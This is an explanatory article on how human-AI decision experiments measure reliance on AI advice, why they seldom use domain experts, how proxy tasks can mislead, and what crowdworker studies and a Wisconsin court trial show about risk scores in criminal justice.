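# Laboratory studies of human-AI decision-making and professional practice: the shortage of expert participants

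## What a human-AI decision study measures, and how it can differ from the job

In human-AI decision-making, an artificial intelligence (AI) system offers a prediction or recommendation about a case, and a person makes the final decision, free to follow the advice or ignore it. Organisations use it in healthcare, finance, criminal justice and hiring, where full automation is often undesirable for safety, ethical or legal reasons, according to *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments in the field. In those experiments, researchers give people cases with AI advice and count how often they decide correctly.

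Many of the tasks are judgments that professionals make at work, such as whether a defendant will be rearrested, whether a borrower will default, or whether a scan shows cancer. Domain experts, the people trained and employed to make these decisions, are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often use novices, who have no training in the decision. Many of these novices are crowdworkers, recruited and paid through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Whether the results also hold for judges, loan officers or radiologists at work is a question of external validity, which is how far a finding extends to people, tasks and settings other than those studied.

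### A typical experiment

The usual procedure comes from psychological research on advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) followed it closely in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They recruited 200 crowdworkers through Prolific and gave each one 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake. Participants first marked a review as genuine or fake without any advice and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer, and for half of them the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced it. They could keep or change their own answer, and they rated their confidence again. Because the researchers knew which reviews were fake, they could score both answers. Participants earned 5.83 euros for taking part and 12 cents for every correct decision.

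The advice did little to improve accuracy. After the advice, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% among participants who saw only the verdict and rose from 53.9% to 56.3% among those who also saw the highlighted words. Guessing would give about 50%.

Human-AI decision studies often ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Without that first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether bad advice misled a participant or the participant would have made the same mistake alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them collected a first answer. This makes the experiment somewhat less realistic, since software at work may well show the AI's verdict together with the case.

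The other feature is the choice of cases. The AI classified 86% of reviews correctly overall, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on eight of them. This gave them plenty of bad advice to study, but it meant a participant who always followed the AI would score 50% in the experiment, compared with about 86% on an ordinary run of reviews.

### The measures, worked through on 100 cases

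Suppose that one person works through 100 cases with a yes-or-no answer, following the same steps. The numbers below are invented.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 | 21 |

The person alone is right in 70 cases (60 + 10), the AI alone in 80 (60 + 20), and the person with the AI in 79. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, where the person with the AI does better than the person alone, from human-AI synergy, where the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. This result shows augmentation, since 79 is more than 70, but not synergy, since the AI alone is right in 80 cases.

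Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same kind of participants used the same interface on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% and people with the AI reached 69%, which beat people alone but not the AI alone (augmentation without synergy). On pictures of birds, people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%, which beat both (augmentation and synergy). They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. If that is right, a participant's skill affects how they use advice as well as their unaided score, and it would be risky to predict an expert's behaviour from a novice's.

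A test of synergy requires the AI's score when it works alone, which many experimenters do not report. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled experiments on generative AI and found augmentation but no synergy on average. Only 171 of their 1,955 effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone.

Neither standard explains where the errors come from. For that, researchers look at over-reliance, which is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting AI advice that is right. An older literature on automation calls them misuse and disuse. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, since in the others the AI merely confirms what the person already thought. They then compute two ratios:

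- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice: 12 / 20 = 60%. The remaining 40% is under-reliance.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps in the face of wrong advice: 7 / 10 = 70%. The remaining 30% is over-reliance.

In their own experiment, participants who saw only the verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. They mostly kept their first answers, whether right or wrong. Highlighting the words raised relative AI reliance to 39% and left relative self-reliance roughly unchanged.

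Other researchers ignore the first answer and divide by all the cases in which the AI was wrong to measure over-reliance, or all those in which it was right to measure under-reliance. On the invented table, over-reliance is then 13 / 20 = 65% and under-reliance 8 / 80 = 10%. These figures suggest that the person trusts the AI far too much, whereas the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues suggested slightly too little trust for the same 100 decisions. Most of the difference comes from the ten cases that the person and the AI both got wrong. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which denominator each used.

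Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that counting right and wrong acceptances, whatever the denominator, mixes up how often a person follows the AI with how well the person chooses when to follow it. They instead compare the participant with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. In the table, those two answers differ in 30 cases, and the person sides with the AI in 15 of them. If the case files contain enough to show who is right each time, the ideal decision-maker sides with the AI 20 times and gets 90 cases right overall. Someone who sided with the AI only 15 times, but always when it was right, would get 85. The participant gets 79, which is 11 fewer than the ideal. Five of those 11 come from following the AI too seldom and six from following it in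 the wrong cases.

If the files contain nothing that helps the participant tell good advice from bad, the best policy is to follow the AI every time and collect 80. The appropriate level of reliance therefore depends on what information the experimenter gives the participant, and simplifying the task can change it.

The distinction that Guo and colleagues draw matters in practice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice based on several kinds of data. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The overall score improved with no sign that people had become better at spotting bad advice.

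All of these measures suit a system that gives one verdict per case. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that they fit chatbots poorly, because there is no single moment in a conversation when the user accepts the advice, and one answer may contain both correct and incorrect sentences.

### Four departures from the job

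A researcher can compute all these figures correctly and still learn little about the workplace. An experiment can differ from the job in its participants, task, stakes, and setting. These differences are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together. For example, crowdworkers cannot read mammograms, so a researcher who replaces radiologists with crowdworkers will usually change the task too. If the results then differ from those in the clinic, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

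Participants' expertise matters because people need some independent understanding of a case to reject bad advice about it. The crowdworkers in the hotel-review experiment were barely better than chance on their own, so they had little basis for rejecting wrong advice. Experts may also want something different from the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggested that experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

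The content of the task covers the information on the screen, the base rate (the share of cases that are positive, such as fraudulent payments), the options open to the participant, and how the scoring weighs different errors. All of these can change while the participants stay the same. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that reach such analysts at work. The analysts could only accept or reject a purchase, though at work they can also pass it to a senior colleague. The researchers scored only accuracy, so blocking a small honest order counted the same as letting through a large fraudulent one.

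The base rate is the least visible of these choices, but it can greatly change how often an AI's flags are correct. For example, an AI might flag 90% of fraudulent purchases and, by mistake, 10% of honest ones. If half of 1,000 purchases are fraudulent, it raises 500 flags, of which 450 (90%) are correct. If only 15% are fraudulent, it raises 220 flags, of which 135 (about 60%) are correct. An analyst who learned to trust the flags in a study with an even split would trust them too much in a job with the lower base rate.

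Participants' answers normally have no consequences for patients in a reader study, in which several clinicians each interpret the same set of past images, or in a vignette study, in which participants decide on written descriptions of cases. An experimenter can score a missed cancer as ten times worse than a false alarm, but no patient goes untreated because of the miss. A wrong answer about a hotel review cost the participant 12 cents, whereas a professional's mistake can harm a patient or a defendant, and the professional may have to answer for it. It is not obvious how these higher stakes affect the use of AI, since fear of blame might make a doctor check the AI's verdict more carefully or make it harder for the doctor to overrule it.

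A study's setting can also differ from the job in workload, time pressure, access to colleagues, and whether people use the system for one session or for months. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly measure reliance in one-off encounters and know much less about how it develops as people gain experience with a system. A radiologist who has seen an AI err on the same kind of shadow for a year knows of a weakness that a first-time user in a laboratory does not, but may also have stopped looking closely at the scans the AI clears.

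### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the best-known scheme for sorting studies by how close they are to real use. They designed it for testing whether an AI system's explanations of its own output are any good, but researchers now apply their terms more widely.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher measures a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few factors a model uses. This is inexpensive, and it makes sense when earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters, when a method is immature, or when an experiment with people would be unethical.

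In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the intended use. Participants can be laypeople, so researchers can recruit more of them for less money. They might choose the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and predict the AI's output. Predicting the output is a common proxy task, meaning a simpler task that replaces the real decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-grounded evaluation for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Amarasinghe and colleagues have more reservations about it, arguing that hardly anyone has to predict a model's output at work.

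In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept experts doing a shorter or partial version of the task, because experts are hard to recruit. Amarasinghe and colleagues set a stricter standard. They want the task, data and users to come from the place where the system will run, measures of success that reflect the organisation's goals, and enough cases and the right comparison groups to isolate the effect in question. The earlier fraud experiment meets the first standard but not the second, because it had professional analysts and a real task but the wrong base rate, options and costs.

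The four departures are therefore still needed alongside the levels, which sort studies mainly by participants and task. A reader study with experienced radiologists can belong to the top level even though no patient's treatment depends on it. The 2017 paper's rule that a claim should match its evaluation carries over best. A human-grounded experiment can support a claim about how people in general respond to a kind of advice, but a claim about what happens when a particular profession uses a particular system needs evidence from that profession.

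The rule matters most where a law or company policy relies on a person to check an AI. Lai and colleagues say that experiments of this kind can inform regulatory requirements. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that even much more capable systems will need human oversight for legal and societal reasons, and that their mistakes will become harder to detect. A requirement of human review rests on the empirical assumption that the reviewer will catch more errors, or worse ones, than they introduce. In the invented table, the reviewer corrects 7 of the AI's 20 errors but changes 8 of its 80 correct answers to wrong ones, so the check makes the decisions slightly less accurate. The check might still be worth having if the 7 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 8 new ones were false alarms.

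Only evidence about the actual reviewers can show whether such a check works. When the crowdworkers who judged hotel reviews answered correctly at first and then received wrong advice, they kept their answer about 70% of the time. A regulator who expected the same of a bank's fraud team would be assuming that training makes no difference, that people resist wrong advice as readily from an AI that is seldom wrong as from one that is wrong half the time, and that people concentrate about as well for 12 cents as they do at their jobs.

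## Which tasks and participants published studies use

Evidence about the actual reviewers is scarce, at least in the research that computer scientists publish. Lai and colleagues reached this conclusion in a 2021 survey, a later version of which appeared in 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They went through the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of seven conferences, four on how people use computers and on the social effects of algorithms, and three on natural language processing. They then checked the references in the papers they found and the later papers that cited them.

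The survey covers over 100 papers according to its abstract, but its methods section describes more than 130 candidates, of which over 80 were in scope. The figure of over 80 is more likely to be right, because the survey's table of tasks cites only 73 different papers.

### The tasks

Lai and colleagues sort the tasks into nine groups. The right-hand column below shows the number of papers they cite for each group, and some papers appear in more than one group.

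| Group | Examples of tasks | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Law and civic life | Predicting rearrest, bail outcomes, child maltreatment | 12 |
| Medicine and healthcare | Diagnosing a disease, reading chest X-rays, assessing stroke patients | 8 |
| Finance and business | Predicting income, approving loans, estimating property prices | 15 |
| Education | Predicting grades, deciding on admissions | 7 |
| Leisure | Choosing music or films, playing chess | 13 |
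| Employment and office work | Deciding on promotions, scheduling meetings | 6 |
| Artificial | Choosing medicines for aliens, counting jellybeans | 9 |
| Generic | Naming objects in pictures, judging the tone of a review | 6 |
| Other | Spotting fake hotel reviews, judging the nutrients in a meal | 12 |

Eleven of the twelve papers on law and civic life concern rearrest or bail. The survey's table lists no task in which participants choose between job applicants.

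Lai and colleagues consider the field a poor guide to whether two results are comparable, since medicine includes both diagnosing cancer and labelling clinical notes. They suggest comparing tasks on four characteristics instead:

- Risk is what depends on the decision. A finding about how far people rely on AI when choosing a film may not hold for bail.
- Required expertise is the training that a person needs to do the task well. High-risk tasks usually need more of it.
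- Subjectivity is the degree to which the right answer depends on who is judging. A borrower either repays a loan or does not, but a song recommendation is good only if the listener likes it, so a researcher cannot easily score it.
- Emulation versus discovery concerns the source of the right answer. In an emulation task, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a horse, the answer comes from human judgment and the AI learns to imitate it. In a discovery task, such as predicting rearrest, the answer comes from later events or from biology, and the AI may find patterns that people miss.

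Most of the studies use discovery tasks because people have more to gain from an AI's help with them. In some of these tasks, professional training may give less of an advantage than the job title suggests, which complicates the comparison between novices and experts. A doctor can check a heart rate against a standard and be sure of the answer, but cannot know in advance which treatment will work best for a patient with cancer.

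Lai and colleagues report that most studies concern high-stakes fields, but Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, classed 39.7% of tasks as high-stakes and 54.8% as low-stakes. They examined 127 articles that appeared in human-computer interaction venues between January 2019 and August 2022. Since 67.7% of the studies did not specify how risky the task was, they judged the risk themselves in those cases. The findings differ partly because the two groups classify some tasks differently. For example, Salimzadeh and colleagues list house-price prediction as low-stakes, whereas Lai and colleagues put it under finance and business, a group they regard as mostly high-stakes.

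Salimzadeh and colleagues also counted the pieces of information a participant had to consider in each task. Among the tasks with fewer than five, over 93% were low-stakes and required no special knowledge. The tasks with the most information looked most like real work and usually required expertise. This is one reason why researchers who change the participants so often change the task too.

### The participants

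Lai and colleagues found that experts seldom take part in the studies they surveyed, although many of the tasks require expertise. They give no figure for this. In 2026, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices. They class the other two as studies of domain or AI users, but in their study-by-study summary they mark only the one on medical diagnosis as a test with a system's intended users. They describe the participants in the other, on classifying leaves, as general.

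In 45% of the experiments, the task was unrelated to the participants' knowledge. In seven experiments, the researchers simulated the AI by inventing its answers instead of running a model, as did researchers in eleven of the papers that Lai and colleagues surveyed. Simulation lets researchers decide exactly when the AI will be wrong, but the invented mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. This matters because an expert's advantage may lie in recognising the mistakes that real systems make.

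*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's decision. At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople. Another 16.2% gave no information about their participants, but Müller presumes they were also laypeople. Six studies (8.8%) included domain experts, and four (5.9%) included AI experts.

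Laypeople were suitable participants for most of these studies, because 69.1% used images from general collections of everyday things that anyone can classify. Only eight studies used images that specialists normally read: six used medical images, one used sonar and one used chess puzzles. Six studies had domain experts as participants, so the shortage of experts in this literature seems to come mainly from how seldom researchers choose specialist tasks, rather than from giving those tasks to laypeople.

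*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 121 studies of systems that explain their output to users, found many more experts. Only 57 of the studies reported how much participants knew about the field, and 35 of those used domain experts. That is 61% of the studies that reported it but 29% of the total. Researchers who recruit experts have good reason to report it, so the true share is probably closer to 29%.

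| Survey | Subject | Studies | Studies with domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raees and Papangelis | Appropriate reliance on AI advice | 22 | 1 (5%) |
| Müller | Saliency maps | 68 | 6 (9%) |
| *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* | Explanations in interactive systems | 121 | At least 35 (29%) |

The differences may come partly from what the researchers wanted to measure. The reliance experiments had 309 participants on average, while 81 of the 121 explainability studies had fewer than 100. A few dozen professionals may be enough to test whether an explanation makes sense to its users. Measuring how often people follow wrong advice takes many more decisions, which crowdworkers can supply quickly.

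### What the surveys leave out

Medical journals have long published reader studies of AI, but the surveys of human-AI decision-making include few of them. Lai and colleagues searched only computing conferences, and Salimzadeh and colleagues covered only human-computer interaction venues. Raees and Papangelis searched Scopus, which includes medical journals, but they looked for terms such as "over-reliance" and kept only experiments that measured it. These criteria would exclude a reader study that reports how many cancers radiologists found with an AI's help but not how they handled its mistakes. Müller searched more widely, using Google Scholar and Web of Science, but only for studies of saliency maps.

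The surveys therefore support the claim that experts seldom take part in the experiments on AI advice that appear at computing conferences, especially in those that measure reliance. They cannot establish what share of all research on AI advice involves experts, because they left out the clinical reader studies. Including those studies would raise the share for medicine, perhaps by a lot, but not for court decisions, lending or recruitment.

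Most of the counts also leave out interviews with professionals, so a low count of experts in experiments does not mean that researchers have ignored professionals altogether. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 graphic designers at an online advertising company that had used an AI to score its designs for more than four years. The study covers professionals using AI in their actual jobs, but the survey by Salimzadeh and colleagues would exclude it because it consists only of interviews. That exclusion is reasonable, because designers can describe how they came to trust or distrust the scores but cannot reliably say how often the scores misled them.

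Some reviews cannot be used to test the claim. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), for example, reviews how researchers pay participants and includes only studies of crowdworkers rather than experts. Ogawa and colleagues also change the claim slightly when they cite the 2021 survey by Lai and colleagues. They list hiring among the high-stakes fields that researchers study without experts, whereas Lai and colleagues complained that there was relatively little research on hiring.

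In a more recent review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that research on reliance in human-computer interaction still largely overlooks realistic decisions.

### Why experts are rare

Researchers often choose a task because data for it already exist. Lai and colleagues say so many experiments are about rearrest because public datasets such as COMPAS, which contains records of American defendants, made the task easy to set up. They say researchers neglected hiring for lack of datasets, even though people were already debating the harm AI might do there. Salimzadeh and colleagues found that one team chose its task because the field had plenty of datasets, and another because earlier studies had used the task.

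When researchers choose a task to fit a dataset, the task may have no experts. Participants in several studies had to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, because a popular public dataset records that. Lai and colleagues call the threshold outdated and somewhat arbitrary. A lender who wants to know an applicant's income would normally ask for proof of it, so researchers have no profession from which to recruit people skilled at this guess.

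Cost is a more obvious reason for not recruiting experts. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people from Prolific looked for grammatical errors, planned trips and answered questions about pictures. Each received £2.25 and could earn a bonus of up to £3, so the total was at most £1,260. The same amount would pay for far fewer radiologists.

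Experts are also hard to recruit, however much a study pays, because researchers usually need the cooperation of the experts' employer. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, studied the diagnosis of prostate cancer from scans. Two of its authors had worked on the 2021 survey, and their co-authors included staff of hospitals in Turkey and Italy and of a radiology practice in Texas. Computer scientists without such partners have little chance of running a similar study.

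The preference for large samples also discourages researchers from recruiting experts. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. If radiologists differ from one another as much as crowdworkers do, an average from 12 radiologists is about five times as uncertain as one from 300 crowdworkers. A reviewer who sees only the sample sizes will prefer the crowdworker study, even if it was meant to answer a question about radiologists.

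Finally, the experiment with people is often an addition to a paper about a new technical method, as it was in 51.9% of the publications that Müller reviewed. A computer scientist who has invented a new kind of saliency map can use crowdworkers to get some evidence within days that people find it useful, and has little reason to spend months arranging access to a hospital.

### Whether proxy tasks predict real decisions

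Researchers who cannot recruit the real users tend to adapt the task to the people they can get. According to Salimzadeh and colleagues, they simplify the task, invent an artificial one or substitute one that crowdworkers already know how to do. Some go further and use a proxy task, in which participants predict the AI's answer instead of making a decision. It is unclear how common proxy tasks are, because Salimzadeh and colleagues give their share as 14% in the results and 25% in the discussion without explaining the difference. In the saliency-map studies, 54.4% of the tasks were about the AI rather than the image.

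Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether a proxy task leads to the same conclusions as a real decision. They showed crowdworkers 24 photographs of meals, together with a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, the explanation consisted of four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and participants had to work out what these had in common. For the other half, the explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

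Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people for the proxy experiment and kept the answers of 183. Participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second experiment, participants decided for themselves whether the meal's fat content was above the threshold, with the AI's recommendation and explanation on the screen. Two comparison groups did the same task, one with no AI and the other with recommendations but no explanations.

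Participants who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the explanations with similar meals, while those who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients. A designer who ran only the proxy experiment would have been wrong about which explanations people prefer when they make their own decisions.

The designer might still have ended up with the better version. In the second experiment, participants recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar meals, although they trusted the lists more. The more useful explanation therefore happened to get higher ratings in the proxy task but lower ratings in the real decision. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of both proxy tasks and trust ratings, and should measure how well people decide.

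The researchers suspect that the reversal has to do with attention. A participant who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, whereas a person making a decision can skim or ignore it. In a third, smaller study, the researchers asked participants to think aloud while deciding, which may have led them to put in more effort. Close observation can thus change how people make a decision even when a study keeps the real decision task.

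The experiments are limited to one invented system and one everyday subject, and the clearest reversal was in ratings rather than accuracy. The two tasks also differed in more than the question, since only participants in the proxy experiment saw the true fat content. But Müller's review, which covers many more studies, points in the same direction. In tasks about the AI, saliency maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong, whereas in tasks about the image, they usually helped only when the AI was right. These are nearly opposite results for a hospital that wants its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

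Müller does not reject tasks about the AI, because some jobs involve them. Developers look for flaws in a model before its release, and safety evaluators may need to predict where it will fail. For these people, predicting the AI's answer is close to the real task. It becomes a proxy only when the conclusion is about other people, such as doctors diagnosing patients.

Buçinca and colleagues used crowdworkers in both their online experiments, and ordinary people are plausible users of a system that judges the fat in a meal. A lack of expertise therefore cannot explain why the results differed. If the same holds in medicine, a study that asks radiologists to predict an AI's output could be as misleading as one that recruits crowdworkers.

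## Criminal justice: online workers and judges using risk scores

Researchers have run many online experiments on predicting rearrest, as well as randomised trials in which judges received a risk score for some defendants and not for others. Criminal justice is therefore a good place to start comparing laboratory results with professional practice.

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit a new offence or miss a court date. American judges see such scores when they decide whether to release someone before trial and when they pass sentence. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, most of the tools are fairly simple statistical formulas based on facts such as age and criminal record. The review distinguishes between how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether judges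 decide better when they have it. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others, since even an accurate score won't improve decisions if judges ignore it.

### Crowdworkers against COMPAS

The best-known laboratory study, Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), tested whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score, predicts reoffending better than people do. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants received no advice and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65%.

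Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which they described as using 137. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items record a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. If so, COMPAS is simpler than the paper implied, but this does not affect the paper's comparison of COMPAS with people.

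Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the earlier experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. The base rate of rearrest was 48%, so expecting rearrest too often did little harm. The descriptions contained only a few facts, all of them useful. Lin and colleagues varied these conditions in new experiments with 645 crowdworkers, who made 32,250 predictions. Participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy.

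With feedback, participants were right 64% of the time on the original records and COMPAS 65%, almost the same result as before. Without feedback, participants were right 62% of the time.

The results were different when participants had to predict rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the same defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, although the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. Of the 40 wrong answers per 100 given without feedback, only about 11 could have been missed rearrests, so at least about 29 were false alarms.

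A rule predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have scored the same 89%, so Lin and colleagues also checked how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. They used two other sets of records, which included ten further factors such as employment and drug use. The extra information helped a statistical model but hardly helped the participants. In one set, the half of defendants whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R, an established risk score, and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own model. The differences were smaller in the other set, where the figures were 57%, 62% and 66%.

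Lin and colleagues used crowdworkers throughout, so changes to the task alone turned a near-tie into a clear advantage for the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the original tie a likely artefact of the feedback. That is only partly right, since removing the feedback from the original task lowered participants' accuracy by only two percentage points. Feedback had a much larger effect when the base rate was low.

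Judges usually work under the harder conditions. They may never find out what happened to the people they released, and their files contain much that is irrelevant to risk. But neither experiment included a judge, so the results can't establish how well judges predict reoffending. Lin and colleagues point to earlier studies in which algorithms predicted it better than judges and correctional officers did.

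### Crowdworkers with a score on the screen

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a risk score to study how people use one. They based it on the records of 47,141 defendants whom American courts had released before trial, using five features, including age, type of offence and previous arrests. If one defendant broke the terms of release and another did not, the first would have the higher score about 67% of the time, which is similar to the accuracy of the tools that courts use.

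The 554 crowdworkers each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would be arrested or miss court if released. The study randomly assigned participants to see the score or not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that those who saw it predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. In the terms used earlier, this is augmentation without synergy. Participants who were more confident in their performance tended to do worse.

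Green and Chen did not collect a first answer from each participant. They measured the score's influence by comparing the two groups' average estimates for the same defendant:

influence = (average with the score − average without it) / (score − average without it)

Suppose participants without the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and participants who see it say 40%. The influence is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5, so they moved halfway towards the score.

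The score's influence differed by race. When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, it raised their estimates 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to give an estimate above the score for black defendants. A score that treated both groups alike could still widen the gap between them because of how people used it.

A judge who thinks that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court must still weigh that risk against what jail would do to the person's job and family. Green and Chen studied both the prediction and the decision with 2,140 crowdworkers in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). The risk score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also made their decisions about release more sensitive to differences in perceived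 risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a similar task about government loans for home improvements, the score made participants more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and they gave out 8.3% less aid.

Green and Chen accept that their participants differ from judges. They defend such experiments as a way to find problems before a court adopts a tool, and cite evidence that judges have many of the same biases as laypeople. These arguments justify running the experiments first, but they give little reason to expect effects of the same size in court.

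### The trial in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, at the hearing where a judge sets the terms for releasing an arrested person before trial. The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It rates, from 1 to 6, the risk that the person will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime, and it flags the risk of violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A further formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

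Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so whether the judge received the printout was effectively random. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record.

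The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first arrest. The judge gave a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA (74.8%) and in 705 of 948 cases with it (74.4%). The rates of new crimes and missed court dates were also about the same. The PSA appeared to make the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky, but these effects were small and uncertain.

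The PSA probably changed some individual decisions even though the totals were identical. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a slightly updated version of the same data. The judge decided against the PSA's recommendation in just over 30% of cases, and agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. If agreement rose while the number of signature bonds stayed the same, the PSA probably moved some people towards cash bail and about as many away from it.

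### Outcomes that nobody observes

To tell whether those changes were improvements, a researcher has to know how each person would have behaved on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this for people who got cash bail, because some stayed in jail and others paid and may have behaved differently with money at stake. Because of this gap, called the selective labels problem, records can show that a released person committed a new crime but not that cash bail was unnecessary.

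Laboratory researchers can choose cases whose outcomes are known. Green and Chen's 2019 experiment used only defendants whom courts had released, so the researchers could score every prediction, but participants never saw the people whom judges had considered too risky to release.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare decisions with and without the PSA despite the missing outcomes. The earlier counts from Imai and colleagues, with a new crime as the outcome, illustrate how it works:

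| Decision and outcome | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The table shows directly that one kind of error, a signature bond followed by a new crime, was 1.1 percentage points less common with the PSA. The other kind of error is requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The frequency of this error is unknown in both groups, but the difference in frequency between them is known.

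Because assignment was random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Suppose this share is 65%. Without the PSA, judges gave signature bonds to people who then committed no new crime in 52.4% of all cases, so in another 12.6% they must have imposed cash bail unnecessarily. With the PSA, these figures are 53.1% and 11.9%. If the true share is 75%, the rates of unnecessary cash bail become 22.6% without the PSA and 21.9% with it. The difference is 0.7 percentage points either way.

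The method assumes that the PSA affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This is reasonable as long as defendants do not know whether the judge has seen it.

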